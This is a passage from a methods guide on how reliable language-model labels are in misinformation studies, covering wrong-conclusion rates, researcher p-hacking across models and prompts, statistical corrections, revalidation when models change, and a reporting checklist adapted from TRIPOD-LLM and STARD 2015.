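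The wrong-conclusion rate of about 31% that Baumann and colleagues found for the best models is an average of two rates. When human labels showed no statistically significant difference between groups (none larger than chance would readily explain), GPT-4o's labels showed a difference 26% of the time. When human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Random labels would have had a wrong-conclusion rate of 53%. When GPT-4o's labels did find a real difference, its estimated size was off by about 40% on average.

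Results near the usual cut-off for statistical significance were the least reliable. More accurate labels led to fewer wrong conclusions, but the labels for one task had an F1 of 0.96 and still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee sound conclusions either.

Researchers can also get the result they want by trying different models and prompts. Where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that hasn't been released, so that nobody can try it beforehand.

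Human labels protected best against false findings. With only 100 of them and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels raised it to between 30% and 38%. DSL and a similar correction brought it back down, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

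In a reply titled *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that the choice of model can change results a lot but questions the headline rates. Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as the truth, although a strong model may be more reliable than some crowd workers. They also generated many of the hypotheses automatically, for example by splitting texts by whether they contained a certain word. Few researchers would test such hypotheses, and the word can influence the model's label. Card would have preferred more random splits, where any difference that appears to exceed chance is certainly false.

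Card also doubts the finding that annotator agreement is unrelated to wrong conclusions, because most of the tasks had perfect agreement. The paper explains that the researchers had removed the items on which annotators disagreed. That left little variation in agreement to study, so the finding is weaker than it looks.

The poor results for DSL surprised Card, who cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which DSL needed about 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helped. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues were more positive, but they measured how far estimates were from the right value, while Baumann and colleagues counted whether a result crossed the significance cut-off. A correction can bring estimates closer to the right value and still leave a confidence interval too wide to detect a real difference.

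All these studies assume that some human labels exist. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, bluntly advises researchers who can't collect any not to use model labels.

### When to validate again

A validation applies to one version of a model, with one prompt, on one kind of post. Dobi and colleagues keep the model version fixed where they can and test every update against expert-labelled examples before using it. They also send a random sample of each day's items to human reviewers. If measured prevalence suddenly rises, they treat the rise as suspect until experts have reviewed the items that contributed most to it.

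A team that changes models can save effort by running both the old and new models on the whole collection and checking only the posts where their labels differ. Suppose they differ on 300 of 10,000 posts, and people check a random 100 of those and find the new model right on 60. The new model then gets about 180 of the 300 right and the old one about 120, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points in accuracy across the collection. This measures only the change in accuracy, because nobody checks the posts where the models agree, including those where both are wrong.

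A new topic or platform requires newly labelled posts. In Fiedler's study, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.40 and 0.52 when one model graded two sets of mathematics answers, but only 0.09 and 0.38 when it graded biology answers from the same two sources. A classifier tested on Reddit posts about influenza could likewise do worse on TikTok captions about cancer.

If the medical evidence or the guidance named in the codebook changes, the team has to relabel the affected posts before it scores the model again. The score may then drop even though the model's output hasn't changed.

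### What to report

Two medical reporting guidelines cover much of what readers need: TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that develop or evaluate language models, and STARD 2015, for studies of diagnostic tests. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to research on kidney medicine and found that many papers left out details of their data and prompts and few shared their code. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, studies following STARD 2015 should define the test and the reference standard, report their timing, and include a diagram of how patients moved through the study. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* sets out the plan for STARD-AI, a version for diagnostic AI.

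In a misinformation study, the model takes the place of the test and the final labels take the place of the reference standard. Neither guideline is designed for social-media posts, so the list below adapts their general approach and adds points specific to this kind of study:

- what the team will use the labels for, and the minimum performance it set in advance
- the codebook, with dated copies of the sources that settle a claim
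- the model's exact version, the full prompt and settings, the date of the run, and every other combination the team tried
- how the team chose the posts, each post's chance of selection, and how many posts it dropped at each stage
- who the annotators were, what they could see, and how well they agreed before any discussion
- how the team settled disputes, and how many posts stayed "unclear"
- the four counts in the two-by-two table, with intervals for sensitivity, specificity and precision
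- the estimated prevalence in the full collection, the precision expected there, and any correction applied
- the individual labels and the code, as far as privacy allows
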